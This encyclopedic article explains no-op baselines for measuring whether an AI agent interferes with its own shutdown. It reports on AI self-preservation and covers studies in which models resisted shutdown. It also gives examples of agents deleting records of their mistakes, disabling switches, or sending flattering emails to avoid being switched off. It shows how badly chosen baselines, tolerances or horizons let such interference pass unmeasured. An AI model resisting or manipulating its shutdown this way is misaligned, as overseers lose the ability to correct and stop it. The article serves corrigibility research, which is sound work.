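# No-op baselines for measuring an AI agent's influence on its own shutdown

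## The shutdown problem and the rule against interfering

A no-op baseline is a standard for judging whether an artificial agent has interfered with its own shutdown. "No-op" is programmers' shorthand for "no operation", the action of doing nothing for one time step. To apply the baseline, one compares the chance that people switch the agent off if it takes a given action with the chance that they switch it off if it does nothing. The idea is part of research on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that is good at its work and that people can still turn off.

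Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the problem in three parts. The agent should

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent the pressing of the button, or to cause it, and
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

A program that never does anything satisfies the second part but is useless. Thornley observes that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, poses no problem either, because it has no information that people could switch it off and no means of stopping them. The problem arises with agents that have this information and can disable the switch, copy themselves to another server, or make promises and threats.

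The shutdown problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which treats it as a small version of the wider problem of building corrigible systems, which cooperate with what their creators regard as a correction. Switching a system off is the crudest such correction. The paper places five requirements on an agent's utility function, the score that the agent assigns to outcomes and tries to maximize. Thornley's three parts condense these five, leaving out the requirement that any agents the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five.

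An agent can resist shutdown without fearing death. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips and resists because it expects fewer paperclips once it is off. The AI researcher Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose, using made-up numbers, that finishing a job is worth 10 to the agent, being off is worth 2, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. If the agent doesn't interfere, it can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it can cut the chance to 5% by giving up 1 unit of its work to persuade people not to press the button, it can expect 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 2 = 8.65, so it will do so. Soares and colleagues proved that raising the value of being off only reverses the problem. If that value is 20, the agent gains by getting itself switched off, if necessary by behaving so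 badly that its programmers press the button.

Researchers disagree about how far this reasoning applies. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals, including respecting what people want, so even if survival helps with one goal, it may not be the best choice given all of them. Thorstad also separates what an agent prefers outright from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. A dog, for example, may prefer to eat something off the ground but drop it when told. The experimental evidence is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to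 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad's larger worry is that some remedies make agents worse at their jobs. A rule against interfering would also do this if it misjudged ordinary work.

### Putting the rule above the task

One response to the shutdown problem is to leave the agent's goals unchanged and add a non-interference constraint, a rule that forbids the agent from affecting whether its overseers, the people entitled to shut it down, do so. The rule has lexical priority over the task, meaning that the agent ranks its options by the rule first and considers the task only to choose among options that satisfy the rule equally well. If the designer penalized interference instead, a large enough gain on the task would outweigh the penalty.

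Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give a current form of the argument for this ordering in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their model, a person has told a robot either to shut down or to stay on, and each of the robot's options pairs a switch position with a piece of work. They assume that preferences about the switch and preferences about the work don't depend on each other, so the total value is the value of the work plus a bonus for obeying. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on the work by disobeying. If disobedience can gain at most 10 on one task, a bonus of 11 is enough. With three such tasks, the gain may reach 30, and 11 is too little. Since the number of tasks is unlimited, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus fails because "infinity plus 3" equals "infinity plus 8", so the robot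 can't rank good work above bad.

One solution is to score the robot with a pair of numbers instead of adding the value of obedience to the value of the work. The robot compares these pairs in lexical order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter first. The first number records whether the robot obeyed, and any positive value for obedience will do. The second is the value of the work, and it counts only when the first numbers tie. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five such layers, with the task at the bottom. The argument establishes that a fixed, finite reward for obedience can't express an absolute rule, but it doesn't settle whether the rule should be absolute.

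Absolute rules work poorly under risk, and Benavoli and colleagues give an example. A robot with "do not kill" at the top of its ordering might never drive out for a coffee, since every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. They think "shut down when told" is more tractable because the instruction is clear and its consequences are easier to model. That seems right for an order that someone has already given, but the argument doesn't apply to a ban on influencing whether someone gives the order. In their model, the person gives the instruction before the robot moves, so the robot can't affect that decision. Outside the model, nearly every act slightly changes the chance of a shutdown order, and under strict priority, avoiding even a one-in-a-million change takes precedence over the whole task. A workable constraint probably has to allow small changes in that chance, and so has to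 measure them.

Soares and colleagues distrusted penalties for a different reason. They argued that a penalty for manipulation leaves the incentive to manipulate in place, so the agent looks for methods that the definition of manipulation misses. They compare this to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread. Lexical priority prevents other goals from outweighing the penalty but doesn't remove the incentive behind the interference, so the rule depends heavily on how it defines interference. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which approaches the problem from regulation, is more sceptical. It recommends permissions and outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation, on the ground that designers cannot guarantee a stop from inside the agent.

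### Influence compared with what

The vocabulary for defining interference comes from decision processes, the models behind reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Suppose an agent keeps the books of a small firm, and two managers check on it every evening and decide whether to leave it running. Time is divided into steps, which here are days. The state is the whole situation at one step, including the pile of invoices, what the managers think of the agent, and the position of the off-switch. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as entering invoices or writing to a client. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so each state-action pair has transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions.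 In Thornley's version, the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so a measure of interference built on them can be no more accurate than the agent's beliefs about its overseers.

A counterfactual concerns a run that did not happen, in this case what the managers would have decided if the agent had written a different report. Counterfactuals need care when chance is involved. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an example in which an agent stands still in a room, a person walks in, and one time in ten the person knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone on the occasions when the vase would fall, and should not break the vase on the others. An average over all the occasions can't express this, because it assigns the same one-in-ten chance of a broken vase to each of them. The outcome should instead be compared with what would have happened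 on that particular occasion. A rule that compares only overall chances of shutdown ignores these differences between occasions.

Now suppose the bookkeeping agent has four things it might do today, each with its own chance that the managers switch it off tonight:

- enter the invoices correctly, 1%
- ask the managers to explain a tax rule, 3%
- report a mistake it made last month, 8%
- delete the record of that mistake, 1%

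In one sense, all of these options influence the shutdown decision, since the chance of shutdown depends on which one the agent picks. But interference is a difference between that chance and a baseline, and the rule "do not influence shutdown" doesn't specify the baseline. If the baseline is 1%, reporting the mistake looks like an attempt to get switched off, whereas if it is 8%, entering the invoices looks like resistance.

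The formal work already contains the missing standard, usually by stipulation. Soares and colleagues describe a manipulative action as one that worsens the agent's performance on its task and lowers the chance of a button press relative to a "default" action, which they assume. They also concede that innocent conduct can fit this description. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent obey shutdown commands may convince its programmers that it is trustworthy. Thornley gives the agent three options, Leave, Prevent and Cause. Leave is the baseline, Prevent makes a press less likely than it is under Leave, and Cause makes it more likely. The options affect only whether the button gets pressed. That is fine for proving theorems about preferences, but the bookkeeping agent has no action labeled "Leave", and everything it does has other effects.

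In *Human Control* (2023), corrigibility requires an agent to follow its overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as inappropriate. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that there is a principled line between counsel and manipulation, and notes that even plain true facts can change what a person wants (according to a later note, this may be an overstatement). An agent can also have a reason to influence people. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky describes an agent that takes instructions and will forecast more success if they are easy, so by default it has a reason to steer people towards easy ones. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage such a request.

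### Inaction as the first answer

Research on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal, faced the same question earlier. One proposed baseline was the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tests this baseline in a small simulated world with a moving conveyor belt. An agent that loses points for any departure from the starting state has a reason to interfere with the belt instead of just walking to its goal, because the belt changes the world even if the agent does nothing. The fault is worse when the baseline is applied to shutdown, because a rule against interfering can then require the agent to interfere. Suppose a budget cut makes the managers more likely to switch the bookkeeping agent off. If the agent must keep the chance of shutdown where it was on the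 first day, it has to talk them out of it.

Another candidate is the decision the overseers would reach with full information and unlimited time to think. Byrnes thinks a similar standard for manipulation is worth considering, but has no idea what training would produce an agent that cared about it. The standard also requires a theory of human values, or something close to one, but Thornley turns to the shutdown button because getting agents to do what people want may be too hard.

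An inaction baseline avoids both problems. The budget cut would have happened anyway, so its effect on the managers appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Nobody has to work out what the managers ought to decide, because the baseline is what would happen by default, whether or not that is good. It also looks neutral, much like a world in which nobody had deployed the agent. By 2017 it was already the usual baseline for side effects, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test worlds for learning agents. In 2016, for instance, Amodei and colleagues had proposed penalising the distance between the future under the agent's policy and the future under a null policy, which takes the no-op at every step.

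A no-op is also nearly always available to an agent. For a system that produces text, *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests an empty string. This matters more under lexical priority than elsewhere, since a strict rule can easily leave an agent with no permitted action. If the no-op is the baseline, it always satisfies the rule, because it differs from itself by zero.

The no-op baseline's neutrality is less secure. Managers will sooner or later switch off a bookkeeping agent that enters no invoices. The rule compares the chance of shutdown when the agent does its ordinary work with the chance when it does nothing, so ordinary work can count as making shutdown less likely.

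## What counts as doing nothing

Most of the researchers who defined the no-op were writing about side effects such as broken vases, and a vase breaks or survives whatever anyone thinks of the agent. Overseers watch an idle agent and react to it. Small differences in what "doing nothing" means can therefore change the chance of shutdown a good deal. Four definitions are in use:

1. An off step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the no-op is an action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step.
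2. An idle action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, include among the agent's ordinary actions one "for which the agent does nothing". In their grid worlds the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing.
3. A frozen world. Nayebi introduces a symbolic action that leaves the state exactly as it was. The agent can't choose it. Its real options are to disable the off-switch and act, to wait for a person's approval, or to switch itself off, and the symbol appears only inside a formula for measuring impact.
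4. The null policy. It needs one of the other definitions to settle which no-op the agent repeats.

Let f(S, a) be the state that follows state S when the agent takes action a. Nayebi's no-op freezes the world, so f(S, no-op) = S. If the no-op is an idle action instead, f(S, no-op) is the state the world reaches after that step without the agent's intervention. The two definitions agree only in a static environment, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

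Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used a world where nobody ever turned the agent on as their baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that this isn't quite the same as a world where the agent is present but does nothing, because an agent's presence can change its surroundings. A firm that has installed a bookkeeping agent may already have let its human bookkeeper go. If the agent idles, nobody enters the invoices, whereas a firm that never bought the agent still has a bookkeeper to enter them.

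### A car and a door

Suppose an agent is driving a car at 30 metres per second, a bend begins 60 metres ahead, and a time step lasts one second. The definitions of doing nothing lead to different futures.

| No-op | One second later | At the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Off step | The car brakes if it has a fail-safe for a silent driver, and otherwise rolls on | If the car has rolled on, the agent is running again and steers |
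| Idle action | The car is 30 metres further on, with the steering as it was | The agent steers |
| Frozen world | The car is still 60 metres from the bend | The agent steers, but gets there a second late |
| Null policy, repeating the idle action | The car is 30 metres further on | The car leaves the road |

One idle second is therefore harmless, but three cause a crash. Turner and colleagues show that the length of inaction also matters with an off-switch. In their example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. If "doing nothing" lasts for only one step, the imagined idle agent waits once, then disables the switch on the next step. The agent stays on in both futures being compared, so disabling the switch at once looks almost harmless. With each step weighted at 0.996 of the one before, as in their experiments, their formula gives a penalty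 of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. To remedy this, they have the imagined agent keep doing nothing, which is called the null policy.

Even "idle action" is ambiguous for a robot with motors. Suppose a robot's arm is holding a heavy sprung door open. If the robot loses power, the door swings shut. If it stays on but sends the arm no new command, the door stays open if an engineer set the motor controller to hold its last position, and closes if the controller falls back to zero force. Either behavior can reasonably count as doing nothing. Now suppose an overseer has to walk through that door to reach the off-switch. Holding the door makes shutdown more likely than it would be under a zero-force baseline, and letting go makes it less likely than under a hold-position baseline. A default in the motor software can therefore determine which of the two actions a rule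 against interfering forbids.

A frozen world differs from the other baselines because a forecast of shutdown needs time to pass. Suppose a manager is halfway across the room on the way to the switch. If the world stays frozen, the manager never arrives and the chance of shutdown is zero. If the world starts moving again after one step, the manager arrives a step late. In either case, the comparison attributes the effect of the manager's walk to the agent, which is the same fault that made the starting state a bad baseline. Nayebi's formula mostly avoids this problem because it can measure whether the switch still works, which doesn't require predicting a decision.

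For tasks with many steps, Nayebi no longer uses the frozen world. The no-op is instead a command that designers may include among the agent's real ones, and the agent must not choose an action that erodes human control more, on average, than the no-op would. The designer rates every action, including the no-op, for how much control it erodes, and the strictness of the whole rule depends on the no-op's rating. If that rating is 0.02, this condition permits any action rated 0.02 or less, and if it is 0, only actions rated 0 are permitted.

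### An idle agent that is already off

Defining "doing nothing" as being switched off works well for measuring whether an agent broke a vase, because we can compare what happened to the vase with what would have happened if the agent had been off. The definition becomes circular when we measure the agent's influence on its own shutdown. The baseline should give the probability that people would turn off an idle agent, but this definition assumes that the idle agent is already off.

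If "shutdown" means that the agent isn't running, the chance of shutdown under the no-op is 100% by definition. An agent that enters invoices and has a 1% chance of being shut down tonight then counts as having cut that chance by 99 percentage points. The agent can satisfy the rule only by switching itself off, which the rule was also supposed to discourage. The never-deployed baseline has the opposite defect. Nobody can switch off an agent that was never switched on, so the baseline chance is zero, and anything a working agent does can only count as raising it.

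A designer could count only the overseers' decision to press the button, whether or not the agent is running. That helps, but the chance of shutdown still depends on what the overseers see, which this definition doesn't specify. If managers find the program dead, they have no reason to press the button and may restart it, so the chance is low. If they notice only that the invoices have stopped, they may well decide to get rid of the program, so the chance is high.

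The better reading is probably narrow: the agent contributes nothing to the world during the step, as if it were off, but its switch stays at "on" and everyone treats it as running. This is easy to simulate by making the position of the switch a separate variable. But the off step then becomes an idle action, and somebody still has to decide what overseers see when a running agent contributes nothing. Real overseers may have logs, a status light or a bill for computing time, all of which look different when a program is on but idle than when it is off.

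### Whether inaction is neutral

A no-op is an action, and it has consequences like any other. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot but probably means a crash for an agent driving on a highway. They think the problem is worst for a baseline that restarts at every step, because the agent is then always in the middle of doing something. Starting the baseline only once, at the beginning, doesn't reliably solve the problem, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

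Suppose the bend takes ten seconds to drive through, and each second the measure compares steering with idling from then on. Idling would always end in a crash and steering wouldn't, so the agent is penalized each second for not crashing. The measure therefore counts ordinary cornering as ten large interventions.

One may reply that this is an objection to a badly chosen idle behaviour, not to the comparison itself. Lindner and colleagues consider replacing the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, which for a car might mean slowing down and pulling over. They add that designing such a policy takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. A safe default also need not have a neutral effect on shutdown, since passengers may be quick to switch off a car that keeps pulling over.

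Moral philosophers have long argued about whether someone can do something by keeping still, or can only let it happen. In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett (1980) imagined a man called Henry in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. Some of the dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit if Henry stays completely still for two minutes, but not if he moves at all. In the text in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, Bennett lets the audience decide what happens next, provided that it is something big. In Warren Quinn's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts, the circuit sets off an explosion that kills a man called Bill.

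Under Bennett's test, a person brought about a result if most of the ways they could have moved would not have led to it. Otherwise, they allowed it. Staying still counts as one of these ways, "the null way" of moving. In Henry's case, it is the only one that closes the circuit, so he sets off the explosion by keeping still.

Most people disagree. Their intuition is that Henry merely lets Bill die, and some philosophers have concluded that nobody can do anything by doing nothing. Quinn adds a case in which any movement trips a motion detector and kills Bill. Most of the ways Henry could move now lead to Bill's death, so Bennett's test implies that Henry merely allows the death when he waves his arm, which sounds wrong. But another case, from Bennett, supports his view. A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest, and she will suffocate if he stays there. It is hard to say that he merely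 lets her die. In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett guesses that people judge Henry as they do out of habit. Keeping still usually has the same result as nearly everything else a person might do, so people get used to treating it as a way of allowing things, and they do the same in a rare case where it doesn't fit.

A no-op baseline assumes the popular answer, that keeping still counts as doing nothing. It scores Henry at zero if he keeps still and assigns him the whole effect if he scratches his nose. Whatever its merits as a theory of blame, this rule can badly mismeasure an agent's influence on its own off-switch. Suppose Bennett's circuit is wired to jam that switch. If the agent keeps still, the switch jams, but the baseline records no interference because the agent did exactly what the baseline describes. If the agent stirs the air, the switch keeps working, and the baseline counts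 this as making shutdown more likely. Bennett remarks that it takes work to set up a case in which stillness is almost the only way to bring about something interesting. Such cases seem much easier to find among supervised machines. A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go of it, and plenty of software restarts or kills a program that has stopped responding.

Bennett also has an argument that shows how the off step differs from the idle action. Alan Donagan had proposed comparing what a person does with what would have happened if the person had not exercised agency, perhaps because they were asleep or in a trance. In Bennett's counterexample, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry can barely control a muscular spasm that would jerk his hand onto an alarm button. If his agency lapses, the alarm goes off. By Donagan's standard, Henry is therefore actively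 keeping the alarm silent, although he seems only to be refraining from setting it off. The same problem arises for a robot arm that would drop onto a button in a power cut. Holding the arm up counts as an intervention if the baseline is an off step, but as doing nothing if the baseline is an idle action that holds the last position.

### The no-op for a language-model agent

In a grid world, the designer writes the no-op into the list of actions. An agent built on a language model usually has no such entry. The model computes only when another program calls it. That program sends it the conversation so far, carries out any commands in the reply, such as running code or sending an email, and calls the model again with the results. The empty string is only one of at least four candidates for the no-op:

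- an empty reply, which may reach the overseers as a blank message or an error, or may just cause the program to call the model again
- a wait, in which the agent issues a command to pause for ten minutes, say, and the overseers see a task still in progress
- ending the turn, in which the agent stops with a short note and hands control back to a person
- a refusal, in which the agent writes that it won't do the task and perhaps gives a reason

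All four are outputs of a running model, so they are at best idle actions. In a true off step, the surrounding program would skip the call to the model, and the model can't choose that. Nayebi's one-step model also makes some of these distinctions. Its agent can wait for approval, switch itself off, or send an empty message, and none of these is the no-op.

What counts as doing nothing also depends on the length of a time step. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If each token is a step, the model can't do nothing, because it has to pick some token, even if it picks the marker that ends its turn. Picking that marker at the start gives an empty reply, but picking it halfway through can leave a message such as "I have deleted the", which would worry most managers more than an empty reply. If a step is a whole reply, the model can leave the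 reply blank, and if it is a whole task, doing nothing may mean staying silent for hours.

Refusal is the hardest to classify. Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, observes that staying home last night is the same thing as not going out, so it isn't obvious whether a consequence of it came from something a person did or didn't do. A refusal is likewise both a task left undone and a message that the agent composed. An agent whose message argues persuasively for keeping it on is hardly doing nothing, but a designer who thinks of refusal as the cautious option could easily use it as the baseline.

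The choice of baseline can reverse how the same action is judged. Suppose the managers have asked the bookkeeping agent for today's accounts, and the chance that they switch it off tonight is 20% after an empty reply, 15% after a refusal, 8% if it ends its turn with a note, and 4% if it waits. These figures are invented, but the order is plausible. Suppose also that the chance is 8% if the agent reports a mistake it made last month. Compared with a refusal, the honest report lowers the chance of shutdown by 7 percentage points and looks like resistance. Compared with waiting, it raises the chance by 4 points and looks like an attempt to get switched off, while compared with ending the turn, it has no effect.

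A designer has to specify the agent's no-op as an exact output, along with what the surrounding program does with that output and what the overseers believe it means. A pause that everyone has agreed on in advance is probably the best candidate, since the overseers learn little from seeing one, although they will learn a good deal from a week of pauses.

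## Comparing the chance of shutdown with and without an action

Once a designer has chosen a no-op, a subtraction measures the agent's influence on its own shutdown. The shutdown difference of an action a is

D(a) = P(shutdown | do a) − P(shutdown | do no-op),

where P is a probability and both terms start from the same state. With waiting as the no-op, the bookkeeping agent's honest report of its mistake has a shutdown difference of 0.08 − 0.04 = +0.04. A positive number means that the action makes shutdown more likely than idling would, and a negative number means that it makes shutdown less likely.

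### Why the formula says "do"

The word "do" marks an intervention. The formula describes what would happen if the agent took the action, regardless of what usually leads it to do so. Past records instead show how often shutdown followed when the agent happened to act that way.

Suppose a software fault occurs on 10 days in every 100. Whatever the agent does, the managers switch it off for repairs on half of those days, and the chance of shutdown on each of the other 90 days is 2%. The overall chance is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8% whether the agent waits every day or works every day, so the shutdown difference is zero. Now suppose the agent always waits on fault days, and also waits on 10 of the other days because no invoices have come in. The records would then contain about 5.2 shutdowns in 20 idle days, a rate of 26%, against 2% on working days. Someone who compared only these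 rates would wrongly conclude that working protects the agent from shutdown.

The two readings agree if the agent knows about the fault and compares its actions on the same kind of day. They differ when a factor missing from the agent's model affects both the agent's conduct and its overseers' decision. A predictor trained on old logs could easily leave out such a factor.

Soares and colleagues found a related mistake in one of their own candidate designs, which values each action on the assumption that nobody will press the button. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If the agent builds the arm and the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the design values building the arm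 at 10 and the agent builds it. They liken this to evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. The shutdown difference measures only how the arm changes the chance that the button is pressed. If nobody else would press it, the arm raises that chance from 0 to 0.5, so the difference is +0.5.

### Setting a limit on the difference

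A constraint also needs a limit, which the formula doesn't supply. An absolute limit of 0.02 permits any action whose shutdown difference is between −0.02 and +0.02. If the chance of shutdown under the no-op is 4%, this permits actions that lead to shutdown between 2% and 6% of the time. A one-sided limit restricts changes in only one direction, so a ban on lowering the chance by more than 0.02 permits any chance from 2% to 100%. Research on side effects uses both forms. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a "truncated" difference counts only losses, such as states the agent can no longer reach, while an absolute difference also counts gains.

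The size of the limit matters just as much, and a limit of zero is unworkable because nearly every act changes the chance of shutdown slightly. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes the same difficulty for moral rules that override everything else. Almost any act has some chance of breaking a promise that the person has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises forbids almost everything if it applies to any chance of a breach. If it applies only when a breach is certain, it almost never applies. Huemer's third option is a threshold. For shutdown, this threshold is the tolerance, the largest shutdown difference that the constraint allows.

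*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with strict (lexical) priorities can give satisfactory guidance even in risky situations.

A tolerance also changes how lexical priority works. The agent has to treat every action within the tolerance as equally acceptable and then choose among them by the task. If it instead ranked actions by how close their shutdown differences were to zero, the no-op would always come first, and the task would matter only among actions that tied with it. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the agent can send either of two emails, one with a shutdown difference of 0 and the other with −0.019. If the second is even slightly better for the task, the agent sends it.

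### Over what period, and how often

Thornley counts only whether someone presses the button at the next time step, so a limit on that chance misses slow effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, a baseline that restarts at every step already includes the broken vase. The remedy is to compare two inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures where the agent does nothing further, one starting after the action and the other after the no-op.

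The designer then has to choose a horizon, the number of future steps over which shutdown counts. Suppose the agent can delete an automatic alert, and that doing so permanently cuts the daily chance of shutdown from 2% to 1%.

| Horizon | Chance of shutdown after the no-op | Chance after deleting the alert | Shutdown difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 1% | −0.01 |
| 30 days | 45% | 26% | −0.19 |
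| 69 days | 75% | 50% | −0.25 |
| 365 days | 99.9% | 97.4% | −0.02 |

With a tolerance of 0.03, the constraint permits the deletion if the horizon is a day, forbids it if the horizon is a month, and permits it again if the horizon is a year. Over a long enough period, shutdown is nearly certain with or without the deletion, so the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. For the same reason, an agent that postpones an inevitable shutdown from Monday to Friday scores zero if the horizon is a week.

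One way to avoid this is to add up the differences over all future steps, giving each step less weight than the one before, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* does for its own measures. The designer still has to choose how quickly the weights shrink. If each day counts for 0.9 of the previous day and the weights add up to 1, postponing a certain shutdown by four days scores 0.9⁴ − 1, or about −0.34.

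These chances are also hard to compute. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe limits on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state within a horizon, and note that these limits are hard to handle directly. Some researchers instead use the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. This number is never smaller than the chance of entering one, so using it is cautious when the limit applies to a single chance. But a shutdown difference subtracts one chance from another, and the difference between two overestimates can be too large or too small.

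The limit can apply to each action or to a running total. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the managers will switch the agent off at a quarterly review, and that each flattering email lowers this by one percentage point compared with not sending it. A limit of two percentage points per action permits every email, and twenty of them lower the chance to 40%. A limit of ten percentage points on the total stops the agent after ten emails.

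Huemer regards it as a paradox that two acts can each fall just below the threshold, so that each is permissible whether or not the person performs the other, and yet doing both is forbidden. With a running total, the agent may send the tenth email but not an identical eleventh, so what it may do today depends on what it has already done. This seems acceptable, since without a running total an agent could bring about any result in small enough steps. The total should add the absolute values of the differences, so that the agent can't offset one change with an opposite one.

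Wachi and colleagues also distinguish limits that hold on average from limits that hold with certainty. For example, an agent that changes the chance of shutdown by a total of 0.8 in one run out of ten, and leaves it unchanged in the other nine, meets a limit of 0.1 on average but violates a limit of 0.1 in every run.

### Prevent, Leave and Press

The comparison works best in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent can choose Prevent, Leave or Cause (which Thorstad renames "Press"). These actions give chances f < g < h, respectively, that someone presses the button at the next step. Suppose the chances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, Leave is the no-op, and staying on is worth 10 to the agent. The last two columns give each action's expected value if being off is worth 2 and if it is worth 20.

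| Action | Chance of shutdown | Shutdown difference | Value if off is worth 2 | Value if off is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | −0.4 | 9.2 | 11 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Press | 0.9 | +0.4 | 2.8 | 19 |

Without a constraint, the agent prevents the press if it would rather stay on and causes it if it would rather be off. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six fairly mild conditions on its preferences and foresight. Under an absolute limit on the shutdown difference, the agent chooses Leave in both cases, whether the limit is zero or any tolerance below 0.4.

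The horizon makes little difference either. If nobody presses the button, the future looks the same whichever action the agent took, including the chance q that someone shuts it down later. The total chance of shutdown after an action with press chance p is therefore p + (1 − p)q, and subtracting the same expression for Leave gives

D(a) = (p − g)(1 − q).

If q is 0.5, the differences are −0.2, 0 and +0.2. A longer horizon shrinks the two nonzero differences but can't change their signs, and the difference for Leave stays at zero.

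The example works because the actions differ only in the chance of shutdown, so any nonzero shutdown difference must come from interference. Forbidding Prevent and Press also doesn't keep the agent from doing any useful work. Leave is by definition the action under which people have full control of the button, so doing nothing is the same as not interfering. In most other states the two differ, because work itself can change the chance of shutdown.

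Thornley accepts this restriction. One reader objected that a competent agent will always lower the chance of shutdown, because people who are happy with an agent don't want to switch it off. The reader added that an agent required to keep the chance constant might stir up fears about AI while making everyone's lives better, or replace its overseers with a random number generator that presses the button at the right rate. Thornley agreed that agents should not always hold the chance constant, but replied that the theorem concerns only states where the agent can influence nothing except the chance of shutdown. In those states, Thornley wants the agent to have no preference among the three actions. This demand is weaker than the constraint, because an agent with no preference might still pick Prevent, which the constraint rules out.

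### Whether raising the chance should count

A one-sided rule that forbids only lowering the chance of shutdown permits both Leave and Press, and the agent chooses between them based on its other goals. If being off is worth 2, it chooses Leave, as it would under an absolute limit. If being off is worth 20, it chooses Press. So the difference between the two rules matters only for agents that have a reason to get themselves switched off, or whose work happens to make shutdown more likely.

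Soares and colleagues forbid causing shutdown as well as preventing it, because an agent that wants to be off may misbehave until someone presses the button. They add that it might commit in advance to acting destructively whenever something disappoints it. Giving the agent a low value for being off at the start is not enough, because its prospects can change while it runs. Suppose being off is worth 2, as before, but the work goes so badly that staying on is now worth only 1. Leave is then worth 1.5 and Press 1.9, so the agent presses the button under the one-sided rule. Thornley keeps both bans, and so does Nayebi (2026), who requires that an agent not seek to press its own button or cause anyone else to press it.

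Thorstad has in mind agents on the verge of causing a catastrophe, and keeps only the ban on preventing shutdown requests. Thorstad's version of the problem specifies the circumstances because the desirable behavior may depend on them. Thorstad also expects a shutdown request to change what many agents want, since it is evidence that something terrible may happen if they continue. An absolute limit would still forbid such an agent to choose Press, unless a separate rule about following instructions took precedence.

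Benavoli and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by using a baseline in which "doing nothing" means keeping the switch in the position the person asked for. If the person has said "shut down", doing nothing turns the robot off, and only blocking shutdown counts as disobedience. If the person has said "stay on", only causing shutdown counts as disobedience. This keeps both bans while letting the robot switch itself off when told to. It leaves open the case where nobody has said anything yet because nobody knows that something is wrong.

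Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further than Thorstad. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, they propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, with obstacles that keep them from reaching it until they have done useful work or developed a dangerous ability. An agent that learned to hack, for instance, would use the skill to open the safe that holds its off-switch. They concede that an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, say by producing disturbing pictures when asked for cute animals. They argue that this is a fairly safe way to fail, since the agent ends up off and its designers can adjust its surroundings and try again. One such adjustment is a slow shutdown, which would make misbehavior a less attractive route to shutdown than doing the work.

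Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, defends a similar design, with shutdown as the primary goal, but lists ways it could go wrong. The agent might destroy the world to make sure it stays off, or first release other powerful systems to check that its shutdown had worked. People might also come to depend on the agent, which could then one day find a way to shut itself down. These are serious objections to giving an agent the goal of being off. A one-sided rule is more modest because it lets the agent make shutdown more likely but gives it no reason to.

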